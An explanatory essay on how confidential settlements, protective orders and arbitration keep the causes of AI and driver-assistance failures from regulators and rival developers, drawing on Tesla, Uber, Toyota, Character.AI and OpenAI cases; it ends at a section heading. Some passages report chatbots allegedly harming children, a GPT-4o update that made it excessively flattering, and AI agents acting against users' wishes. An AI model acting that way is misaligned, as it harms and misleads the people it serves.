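# Confidential Settlements and Safety Learning from AI Failures

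## How a lawsuit over a failure ends, and who learns what from it

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product sue the company that made it. When the product is an automated system, such as a car that steers itself or a chatbot, the lawsuit can win compensation for the victim. It can also reveal why the system failed, because a court can compel the company to hand over records that outsiders would otherwise never see. But most American disputes settle before judgment, often in private, as the legal scholar Gilat Bachar notes in *Just Tort Settlements*.

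A settlement is a contract that ends a legal claim, usually for money. A confidential settlement also restricts what the parties may say about it through a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal specified information. How much safety knowledge is lost this way depends on the stage at which the case ends. In an invented example, a car strikes and kills a cyclist at dusk while its driver-assistance system is steering and braking. The driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, had looked away. The cyclist's widow sues the carmaker.

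### The complaint

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, the document in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and why the defendant should pay. The widow's complaint gives the car model, the place and the date. It alleges that the system failed to recognise a bicycle crossing from the side and that the carmaker knew of the weakness. Anyone can read it, because court files are open unless a statute, rule or order closes them, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Complaints usually stay open even when the settlement is sealed. In 2004 the Center studied federal cases with sealed settlement agreements and found that the complaint remained unsealed in 97% of them.

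The widow wrote her complaint before she had seen any of the company's records. Other victims learn from the complaint that someone has sued over a crash like theirs. Rival developers learn that a competitor's system may have missed a cyclist, which gives them very little to test.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), may already know more. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires carmakers to report a fatal crash within five days of receiving notice of it, if the driver-assistance system was running at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Notice includes a claim, a demand or a lawsuit, so the widow's filing can start the five-day period even if the car sent no data to the carmaker. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, with redactions, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities*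 (2026).

### Discovery and the protective order

In discovery, the next stage, each side must hand over documents, data and testimony to the other. The widow's lawyers ask for the car's logs and video, the software version, the results of tests with cyclists, earlier complaints and the engineers' e-mails. *Confidential Discovery*, a Federal Judicial Center guide (Reagan, 2012), explains that they have a presumptive right to everything material in the carmaker's control, provided they know how to ask for it. Lawyers once filed discovery materials with the court, which made them part of the public record. Courts no longer routinely accept them, so they stay with the parties, and the public has no right to see them.

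The widow could still pass the papers to a journalist or another victim's lawyer unless a court issues a protective order, which forbids the parties to share material obtained in discovery. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the side that wants secrecy must show good cause, meaning that disclosure would cause a specific and serious injury. Practice is looser than the rule suggests. Under a blanket order, the company marks its own documents as confidential, in good faith, and a judge reviews a marking only if someone challenges it. Often the two sides have agreed on the text of the order beforehand (a stipulated order). Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* found that judges sign nearly all stipulated orders.

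The widow's lawyers may agree to the order partly to avoid delay. A manufacturer may refuse to produce anything until the order is in place, which the American Association for Justice, an organisation of plaintiffs' lawyers, describes as common. Reagan also observes that parties hand over documents more willingly when doing so does not make them public, so without an order that keeps the logs from outsiders, the widow's expert might never see them.

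At this point, some people know much more about the crash than others. The widow's lawyers and experts may understand it well. The widow may know less, because an "attorney eyes only" order can keep trade secrets such as source code even from the client. NHTSA does not automatically receive what the lawyers have found, though it has its own power to demand answers from the company. Other victims have a harder time getting the evidence. The American Association for Justice complains that blanket orders bar lawyers from sharing evidence with others who are suing the same defendant, which makes it harder to notice that the defendant has withheld something. In an example from Stanford Law School, lawsuits revealed that Yamaha knew one of its off-road vehicles was prone to flip over, but protective orders kept this information hidden while the vehicle stayed on sale.

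Rival developers learn nothing from the lawsuit, partly by design. Rule 26(c) expressly protects trade secrets and confidential research, which a company wants to keep from its competitors above all. Those competitors could otherwise use the information to check their own cars for the same fault.

A protective order cannot stop the widow from repeating what she learned outside discovery, and news organisations and other outsiders can ask the court to lift it.

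### Motions and sealing

Suppose the carmaker now asks for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the undisputed facts leave a jury nothing to decide. The widow's lawyers file a reply with the test results and the e-mails attached. According to *Sealing Court Records and Proceedings* (Reagan, 2010), the public has a qualified right of access to discovery material once a party files it with a motion that could decide the case. The right is much weaker for papers filed in a dispute over discovery itself.

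To keep the e-mails closed, the carmaker needs a sealing order, which bars the public from seeing a document filed with the court. ACC Docket's *Federal Courts Bring Renewed Scrutiny to Requests to Seal Documents* describes a ruling in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit stressed the "stark difference" between a sealing order and a protective order. Good cause is enough to justify secrecy in discovery, but sealing a court record requires a stronger justification. Judges should seal only what they must, give reasons, and refuse when the only aim is to spare a party embarrassment. But in *Why Are Judges Hiding Judicial Records from the Public?*, the litigator Tammy Stokes (2026) argues that federal courts routinely seal documents in civil cases, sometimes most of a docket, and apply the right of access inconsistently.

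The difference in standards gives the carmaker a reason to settle before summary judgment. The evidence then stays in the lawyers' files under the easier test, whereas the same e-mails might be in a public docket a few months later if the case continued.

### Settlement, arbitration or verdict

Suppose the two sides settle at that point. The widow receives a sum, signs an NDA and drops the case, and the docket records only a dismissal. The parties normally don't file the contract with the court, so sealed settlement agreements appear in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases, even though confidential settlements are common. A judge sees the terms only if the law requires approval or the parties want the court to enforce them. Tesla quietly settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that had prompted a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly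 Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The chatbot company Character.AI has also settled with families of young users.

A protective order ordinarily stays in force after the lawsuit ends. *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* discusses a suit against the pharmacy chain CVS in which outsiders know neither what the company paid nor what the plaintiff, a widow, learned in discovery. A law that voided her NDA would free her to name the sum, but the protective order would still bar her lawyers from showing anyone the test results they hold.

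Arbitration moves a dispute out of court and into a private proceeding, where an arbitrator, rather than a judge or jury, makes a binding decision. The parties must agree to arbitrate. The cyclist never did, but the driver might have accepted an arbitration clause when he bought the car, as users of online services often do in the terms of use. If so, and if the crash injured him too, his claim could run from start to finish without a public complaint.

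A trial reveals the most to the public, which has a qualified right of access to the evidence that a court admits. In August 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The sum comprised $200 million in punitive damages and a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two theories of defect presented in open court, that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads for which it had designed it and that its checks on the driver's attention were inadequate. The plaintiffs also showed that Tesla had crash data it had repeatedly denied having, which a forensic expert they had hired found. Tesla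 replied that it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

That is far more than anyone would have learned from a settlement. Still, a jury has to decide whether a product was defective and who should pay, not which change to the software would have prevented the crash.

### What a settlement can hide

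The widow's settlement can put six kinds of information out of reach, by different means.

| Information | What keeps it from outsiders | Who can still learn it |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | The NDA | The parties, their lawyers and insurers |
| The victim's identity | Initials in place of a minor's name; otherwise little, once a complaint names the victim | Usually anyone who reads the complaint |
| The allegations | A settlement before any complaint, arbitration, or (rarely) a sealed complaint | Usually anyone who reads the complaint |
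| Internal documents | The protective order | The lawyers and their experts; the regulator, if it asks the company |
| The technical cause | The protective order, or an end to the case before anyone has established the cause | The company, and perhaps the plaintiff's expert |
| The remedy | The company's silence about what it changed | The company; the public too, if the change is part of a recall |

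The technical cause of the failure matters most for safety and the sum paid matters least, though the sum is probably what most people think of when they hear of a secret settlement. The cause is also the hardest to recover afterwards, because a settlement can stop the inquiry as well as conceal its results. A court cannot later release an analysis that the widow's expert never finished.

### What another developer would need

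Safety learning means using the causes and remedies of one failure to prevent the next, whether at the same company or at others. If the carmaker's software discarded objects crossing at a certain angle in low light, for example, a rival that knew this could test its own cars in the same kind of crossing. To do so, it would need the software version, the operating conditions, the logs of what the system detected and did, and the cause. It would also want to know whether the fix worked, since copying a failed remedy would do more harm than good.

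The public crash reports have gaps in the same places. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields on NHTSA's form: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions for which its maker designed the system), and the crash narrative. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that these details can be critical and that researchers need the narratives to understand how a crash occurred. NHTSA replied that it must follow federal law on confidential business information, and it left the order unchanged. The agency receives the unredacted reports and tracks fixes separately in its recall records. Outsiders who cannot see the software version may be unable to tell whether a crash happened before or after the update that should have prevented it.

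Frequent updates make all of this harder for AI systems than for a product like a ladder, which an expert can still examine after it breaks. By the time the widow's expert examines the carmaker's software, the company may have replaced it several times, and the expert can test the old version only if someone preserved it.

Getting the logs is also difficult, because the company usually controls them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla also keeps a full set of data on a memory card behind the dashboard, but in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract. When a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) fails, there may be no physical evidence to search. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025)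 says an investigator of such a failure would need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Existing public reports mostly lack this material, some of which is sensitive. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, would add information about the organisation, such as who approved a change and which risks they had assumed would not arise. They also warn that logging what users do raises privacy concerns.

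Even complete access may not reveal the cause of a failure. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI had the system and its training records but, according to Ezell and colleagues, could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone "may have played a part" in combination. So opening the carmaker's files would not guarantee that anyone learned the right lesson.

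### Three positions

Reformers want to limit secrecy in litigation where it would hide a danger to the public, mainly through sunshine laws. Bachar describes state sunshine laws that require judges to consider the public interest before approving a confidential settlement. Researchers at Stanford Law School accept that trade secrets and personal privacy can justify some protective orders, but argue that the use of these orders has spread well beyond such reasons.

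Defenders of confidential settlements argue that secrecy helps victims get paid without a long trial and protects people who do not want their injuries discussed in public. They also argue that if companies could not settle confidentially, they might fight more cases and disclose less in discovery.

Others would look for safety learning outside the courts, through mandatory or protected reporting. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to tell a regulator about specified failures, whether or not anyone sues. Protected reporting shields the person who reports from punishment, or the report from use in court. Lawsuits come late and seldom concern near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. But Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, and NHTSA has declined, because of the burden, to require carmakers to report them.

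Much of this disagreement is about facts. How often does a settlement hide a hazard that regulators and rivals could not have discovered another way? Would companies still settle, and for as much, if they could not buy silence? Do they build safer products when they expect their failures to become public? A separate question is whether reporting systems collect enough information about versions, logs and causes for another developer to act on, or mainly count crashes.

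## AI and driver-assistance cases settled in confidence

Tesla, Uber, Toyota and Character.AI have all settled claims over deaths or injuries in which software played a part, or allegedly did, without publishing the terms. Outsiders know much more about some of these failures than others. The settlements explain only some of the difference, and it matters more whether anyone besides the victim's lawyers was investigating. The table lists the main cases in the order they ended. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents to establish cause, not liability.

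| Case | What happened | How it ended | Fullest public account of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bookout v. Toyota* | A Camry sped up and crashed, Oklahoma, 2007 | Verdict, then a confidential settlement, 2013 | An expert's testimony about the source code |
| Elaine Herzberg | An Uber test car struck her, Arizona, 2018 | Settlement before any lawsuit, 2018 | NTSB report |
| Walter Huang | His Tesla hit a barrier on Autopilot, California, 2018 | Settlement the day before trial, April 2024 | NTSB report |
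| Jeremy Banner | His Tesla hit a truck on Autopilot, Florida, 2019 | Settlement, July 2025 | NTSB report |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | A Tesla on Autopilot ran off the end of a road, Florida, 2019 | Verdict, August 2025, now on appeal | Trial evidence |
| Jovani Maldonado | A Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's car, California, 2019 | Settlement a month before trial, September 2025 | The car's video and data, in the press |
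| Five Character.AI cases | Chatbots allegedly harmed children | Settlements announced January 2026 | The families' complaints |
| Johna Story | A Tesla on Full Self-Driving struck her, Arizona, 2023 | Settlement, June 2026 | A federal defect investigation |
| Genesis Mendoza Martinez | His Tesla hit a fire truck on Autopilot, California, 2023 | Settlement, September 2026 | The complaint and one ruling |

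### Crashes that federal investigators explained

Uber's case settled fastest and left the best technical record. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks, before they had filed a complaint. If there had been no other proceedings, outsiders would have had no court file.

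The NTSB was already investigating, however, and its 2019 report reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was heading into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before braking because the engineers had built in a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

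The board named the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. It also recorded that Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and had removed the one-second delay. A rival could test its own cars for each of those faults. The board's report is among the documents in these cases that come closest to what another developer would need, and it exists even though the claim settled before a lawsuit began.

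The board's findings on the Tesla crashes were less detailed. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died five days after Herzberg when his Model X left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, sped up and hit a concrete barrier at more than 70 miles an hour. His family sued in 2019. According to the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024), Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum the day before the trial was due to begin, and there was evidence that Huang had been playing a video game on his phone.

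By then the NTSB's conclusions had been public for four years. In 2020 the board found that Autopilot had steered the car into the wedge of road between two diverging lanes "due to system limitations", and that Huang had not reacted, probably because the game had distracted him and he relied too heavily on the system. The board also faulted the way Tesla monitored the driver's attention. The impact was worse because California had not repaired the crash cushion in front of the barrier after an earlier collision.

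Jeremy Banner died in March 2019 when his Tesla Model 3 drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Banner for relying on the automation. It also criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. After investigating a very similar 2016 death in Florida, the board had asked six carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads. By 2020, Tesla was the only one that had not formally replied.

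Other carmakers could learn from these reports which situations to worry about, such as crossing trucks, forking lanes and drivers who stop watching. But the reports didn't identify which step in the software went wrong. A competitor's engineers can do much less with the phrase "system limitations" than with the Uber report's explanation that the software delayed braking by one second.

The lawsuits also produced testimony before they settled. In the Huang case, the family's lawyers questioned Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software. According to a transcript that Reuters reported on in January 2023, he said Tesla had staged a 2016 promotional video of a car driving itself. Engineers had mapped the route in advance, drivers had intervened during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while trying to park.

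In the Banner case, a Florida judge ruled in November 2023 that the family could seek punitive damages, finding reasonable evidence that Tesla's managers knew Autopilot had trouble detecting cross traffic. An appeals court reversed that ruling in February 2025, and Tesla settled that July. The judge's summary of the evidence remained public, although no jury weighed that evidence. Some of the discovery in these two cases therefore became public, but it concerned Tesla's knowledge and marketing more than its code.

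### Three Tesla settlements without such a report

Jovani Maldonado, 15, died in August 2019 when a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit him and his father on their drive home from a soccer tournament in Alameda County. Traffic had begun to slow, and his father had signalled and moved right seconds before the crash. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) reported that Tesla and the family settled confidentially about a month before the trial. Neither side responded to requests for comment.

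The New York Times had already made the basic sequence of that crash public in 2021, using the Tesla's own six-second video and data. Neither Autopilot nor the driver slowed the car until a fraction of a second before the impact. But the video doesn't show whether the software missed the vehicle ahead, detected it but misjudged it, or detected it too late, and each of those faults would need a different repair.

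In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable driver-assistance system, struck and killed Johna Story, 71, in sun glare on an Arizona highway. She had got out of her car to direct traffic around an earlier crash. Her family and Tesla settled the lawsuit without disclosing the financial terms, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla settles fatal FSD crash case as scrutiny over assisted driving grows*, an account based on Bloomberg's reporting. The settlement did not keep the hazard from NHTSA, the agency that can order a recall. In October 2024, long before the lawsuit ended, NHTSA opened a defect investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in glare, fog and dust, after four crashes that included this one.

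The most recent case concerns Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at roughly 70 miles an hour, hit a fire truck parked across the lanes at an accident scene near San Francisco. His brother Caleb survived with serious injuries. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* describes a suit partly about marketing, in which the family argued that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led Mendoza to trust the system too much. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed facts but let the misrepresentation claims proceed. He found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the family to rely on Musk's public statements, such as the remark that the system was probably better than a human driver.

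A trial on those claims would have revealed a lot about Tesla's advertising, but perhaps less about why the car did not stop. OECD's *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, attributes the crash to a failure to detect the stationary truck, but no jury tested that explanation. The general danger was already publicly known when Mendoza died. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles since August 2021, a year and a half earlier.

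### What a trial brought out

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the natural comparison because Tesla let it go to a jury and the NTSB had not investigated the crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo, neither of whom was a Tesla customer.

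The case came to centre on crash data that Tesla had denied having. After a crash, a Tesla can send the company a "collision snapshot", which contains video and sensor records from the seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the Model S had uploaded one within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Their forensic expert recovered traces of the file from the car's Autopilot computer, and these led to the copy on Tesla's servers. Tesla's lawyers conceded that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

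The recovered data bore on the cause of the crash. A crash reconstruction expert for the plaintiffs testified that the car's map data marked the area as one where Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was restricted, yet the system stayed on. If he was right, Tesla already had the data to limit Autopilot on that road, as the NTSB had been urging since 2017. Tesla argued that the crash was the fault of McGee, who had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the collision. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

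Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back automotive safety. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending that July. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese report that relays Electrek. They asked the appeals court to void the award or at least cut the $200 million in punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. Tesla's compensatory damages are about $43 million, so the punitive damages would fall to roughly $130 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation. The evidence would remain public even if a reversal spared Tesla the damages.

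Even a trial that Tesla won made public a hazard its engineers had considered and the company's account of how they had dealt with it. Claims Journal notes that in 2023 Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes. In the second, over a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee, the plaintiffs showed the jury an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a potential problem. Tesla replied that the analysis described a theoretical risk rather than a defect, and that its engineers had then designed Autopilot so that it could not make such a turn. The jury sided with Tesla.

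The difference between Benavides and the settled cases cannot be attributed entirely to secrecy, because parties choose which cases to settle. A company has more reason to pay when the documents are damaging, so the evidence behind a settlement may be worse than the evidence that reaches a jury. It may also be less significant, and outsiders cannot tell which. The comparison does show that a trial can expose facts about a company's knowledge and record-keeping that none of the federal crash reports contain. In Benavides, those facts depended on plaintiffs who kept looking for a file that Tesla had told them it didn't have.

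### Toyota's source code

An older dispute shows how much an outside expert can learn with full access to a company's code. From about 2009, Toyota faced hundreds of claims that its cars had accelerated without the driver's intent. The company blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. Plaintiffs suspected the throttle software. NASA engineers studied the electronics for NHTSA and reported in 2011 that they had found no fault that would explain the accidents, but cautioned that this did not rule one out.

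Toyota then had to let the plaintiffs' experts read the source code, but only in a guarded room without an internet connection, and they could not take copies away. One of them, the software engineer Michael Barr, testified in October 2013 in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2007 crash that injured Jean Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. He told the jury that one corrupted bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's fail-safes would not reliably catch the failure. That task appears in the public transcript only as "Task X". Barr's written report of about 800 pages stayed confidential.

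The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled confidentially before the jurors could decide on punitive damages, and within months it had begun negotiating settlements of several hundred other injury claims. It disputed the verdict and said its throttle system was safe. In a 2014 agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted to misleading the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals, but not about software. Barr showed that a software fault could have caused the Oklahoma crash but could not prove that it had.

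Even so, other engineers learned from the case. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who commented on Tesla's crash data, also testified for the plaintiffs and later used the trial evidence to teach software safety. He could do so because a small part of the experts' findings had come out in open court. If Toyota had settled *Bookout* a month earlier, the same analysis would have existed under the same restrictions, but hardly anyone could have used it. The secure room itself did little harm, and it gave the experts access that Toyota would probably have resisted on looser terms.

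### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional or celebrity characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had formed a sexualised attachment to one of the bots and that the company had not responded properly when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Google, also a defendant, had rehired Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in 2024 and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

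In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Nolan found no specific settlement terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The Associated Press (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the agreements.

Progress after that was slow. The federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In Texas the parties jointly asked for a pause, predicting that all the similar cases would settle, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). By July 31 the defendants had signed agreements in Colorado,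 but a judge still had to approve one made on behalf of a minor, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). On October 12, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs and potential litigation liabilities. Any family it still owed money would normally have to claim it alongside the other creditors.

The public knows the most about what the bots wrote, because families can often recover the conversations from a child's phone or account and quote them in their complaints. Chatbot cases therefore start with better public evidence of the failure itself than most car crashes do. The reasons for the failure are much harder to find. Transcripts don't show which version of the model produced a reply, what safety filter it passed through, or what the company's tests had found. Discovery might have answered those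 questions, but the settlements ended it in all five cases. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects lengthy litigation over the remaining legal issues.

Outsiders can at least see some of the remedies. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reported that Character.AI introduced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended chats with its bots. Both changes came before the settlements, so neither depended on a judgment. Other developers could copy them, but without data on whether they worked.

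State officials questioned Character.AI's restriction on users under 18. Kentucky sued the company and its founders on January 8, 2026, the day after the settlement filing in Garcia's case. In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) argues that the restriction covers only users who report being under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that a future owner could reverse the change at any time. The coalition added that several states had tried and failed to negotiate safety terms with the company before the bankruptcy.

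Garcia's lawsuit prompted state attorneys general to investigate, and her settlement did not stop them. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states opened inquiries after the 2024 wrongful-death complaint and identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The value came from the public complaint, which Garcia might never have filed if the company had paid her quickly, as Uber paid Herzberg's family.

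In the bankruptcy, the company also planned to auction its platform on December 1, 2026, along with a large body of evidence: the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan because it contained no safeguards for users, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Their coalition had earlier asked that users be allowed to delete their data before any sale. Deletion would protect people who confided in a chatbot, but it could also destroy records that investigators would need to work out how the bots failed, unless someone preserves a copy under restrictions.

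### Timing, arbitration and claims of confidentiality

Electrek argues that Tesla strategically settles shortly before a jury can hear a case, to keep both the sum and the evidence from the public. The dates fit this reasonably well, since Huang's family settled a day before trial and Maldonado's a month before. Tesla also had reason to grow more cautious after August 2025. According to a Claims Journal headline, it had turned down a $60 million settlement in the Benavides case before losing $243 million. Electrek now estimates Tesla's exposure in driver-assistance lawsuits at up to $14.5 billion.

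But an approaching trial also pushes plaintiffs to settle, and many cases of every kind end shortly before trial. The evidence that Tesla tends to settle after adverse rulings is weaker. Mendoza's family settled 16 months after the judge let the misrepresentation claims proceed, and Banner's family settled after a ruling in Tesla's favour. ClubAlfa points out that no one can know what guided Tesla without seeing the Story agreement. Musk used to say he would rather go to court than settle a lawsuit he considered unjust.

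Tesla once gave a reason for secrecy, when it asked the court to seal the amount of the Huang settlement. Its lawyers argued that other claimants might treat the figure as evidence of liability, which could discourage later settlements, CNBC reported in April 2024. That argument concerns the cost of future claims and does not justify withholding information about what went wrong with the car.

Character.AI told CBS News that it could not comment further. Nearly a week after the announcement, it issued a joint statement with the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that represented the families. Duffy quotes the statement as crediting the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The firm's clients had accused Character.AI of inadequate safeguards. The lawyers may sincerely have thought that the company had improved, but an outsider cannot tell whether the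 agreement obliged them to praise it. The attorneys general viewed the company's safety efforts far less favorably nine months later.

Arbitration clauses take effect earlier in a dispute than settlements do. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a Texas mother who was suing Character.AI testified that the company had tried to force her family into arbitration, arguing that her son had accepted its terms at age 15. She said the terms limited the company's liability to $100. Character.AI denied ever asserting such a limit in her case. Tesla has successfully used arbitration against customers. In 2023, a federal judge in California sent four of the five named plaintiffs in a proposed class action over Tesla's claims about self-driving to arbitration.

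Arbitration hid none of the five settled Tesla deaths, however, since each family filed a public complaint. Story and Maldonado had no contract with Tesla. An arbitration clause can hide far more when the victim is the customer, as chatbot users nearly always are. It may also hide smaller, nonfatal failures from which a developer would hope to learn early.

Tesla also claims confidentiality for what it reports to the government. Electrek found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of the crash reports it files with NHTSA, while General Motors, Ford and Toyota redacted almost none. It is hard to see how nearly all of Tesla's narratives could contain trade secrets when competitors publish their own narratives, though some may contain one that the company has good reason to protect. These redactions apply whether or not anyone sues, so they probably withhold information about many more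 crashes than Tesla's settlements do.

### OpenAI, and settlements with the states

OpenAI's litigation is at the stage Character.AI's had reached in 2025, but involves many more cases. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In one, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son, Mathias, into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death before the boy died by suicide in April 2026. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families could not use strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. OpenAI has also denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents brought one of the earlier suits.

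*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated complaints that eight state attorneys general also filed against the company on October 14, four months after Florida's. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when it had reason to know otherwise, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. In a passage on AI agents that act against their users' wishes, they rely on OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which may lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to admit less.

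A settlement with a state attorney general is quite different from a private one. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay more than $17 billion and to change how it treats children on Instagram and Facebook, in a deal with 47 states and several territories, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). The parties then asked a federal court to turn the agreement into a consent judgment, an order that both sides accept in advance. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) incorporates the whole settlement into that judgment and argues that its substance is fair and reasonable. Anyone can read the promises, and a court can enforce them. By contrast, Character.AI's restrictions on minors remained voluntary after it settled with the families.

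The Meta case concerned social media, but Colorado's attorney general said on the day of the announcement that chatbots pose "a comparable concern". In *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, Whitford and Miller (2026) expected the states to turn to AI companies next, and seven weeks later eight of them sued OpenAI. A public settlement would disclose the remedies, but it would not necessarily release the internal documents or explain the cause of any particular death, because a consent judgment mainly lists what the company must do from now on.

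### No crash investigator for chatbots

A public investigation can also correct early reports about a crash. In 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the first accounts blamed Autopilot. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported the NTSB's finding that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding helps Tesla, and it also gives other carmakers a reason to check what their systems do when a driver floors the pedal by mistake. If the family had sued and settled before anyone published the pedal data, people might have continued to blame Autopilot.

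No agency investigates deaths linked to chatbots and publishes technical accounts of them. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children, and state attorneys general can demand a company's documents. Both look for breaches of the law, and neither has to publish a technical account of a death, whether or not it finds a breach. In the Character.AI cases, the states have described potential violations, such as bots that posed as licensed professionals and exposure of minors to sexual content. They have not explained why the model behaved as it did in its conversations with Sewell Setzer, or whether the company's later changes would have prevented it. Lawyers for his mother, Megan Garcia, might have found out in discovery, which ended when she settled.

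## The case for limiting secrecy in litigation

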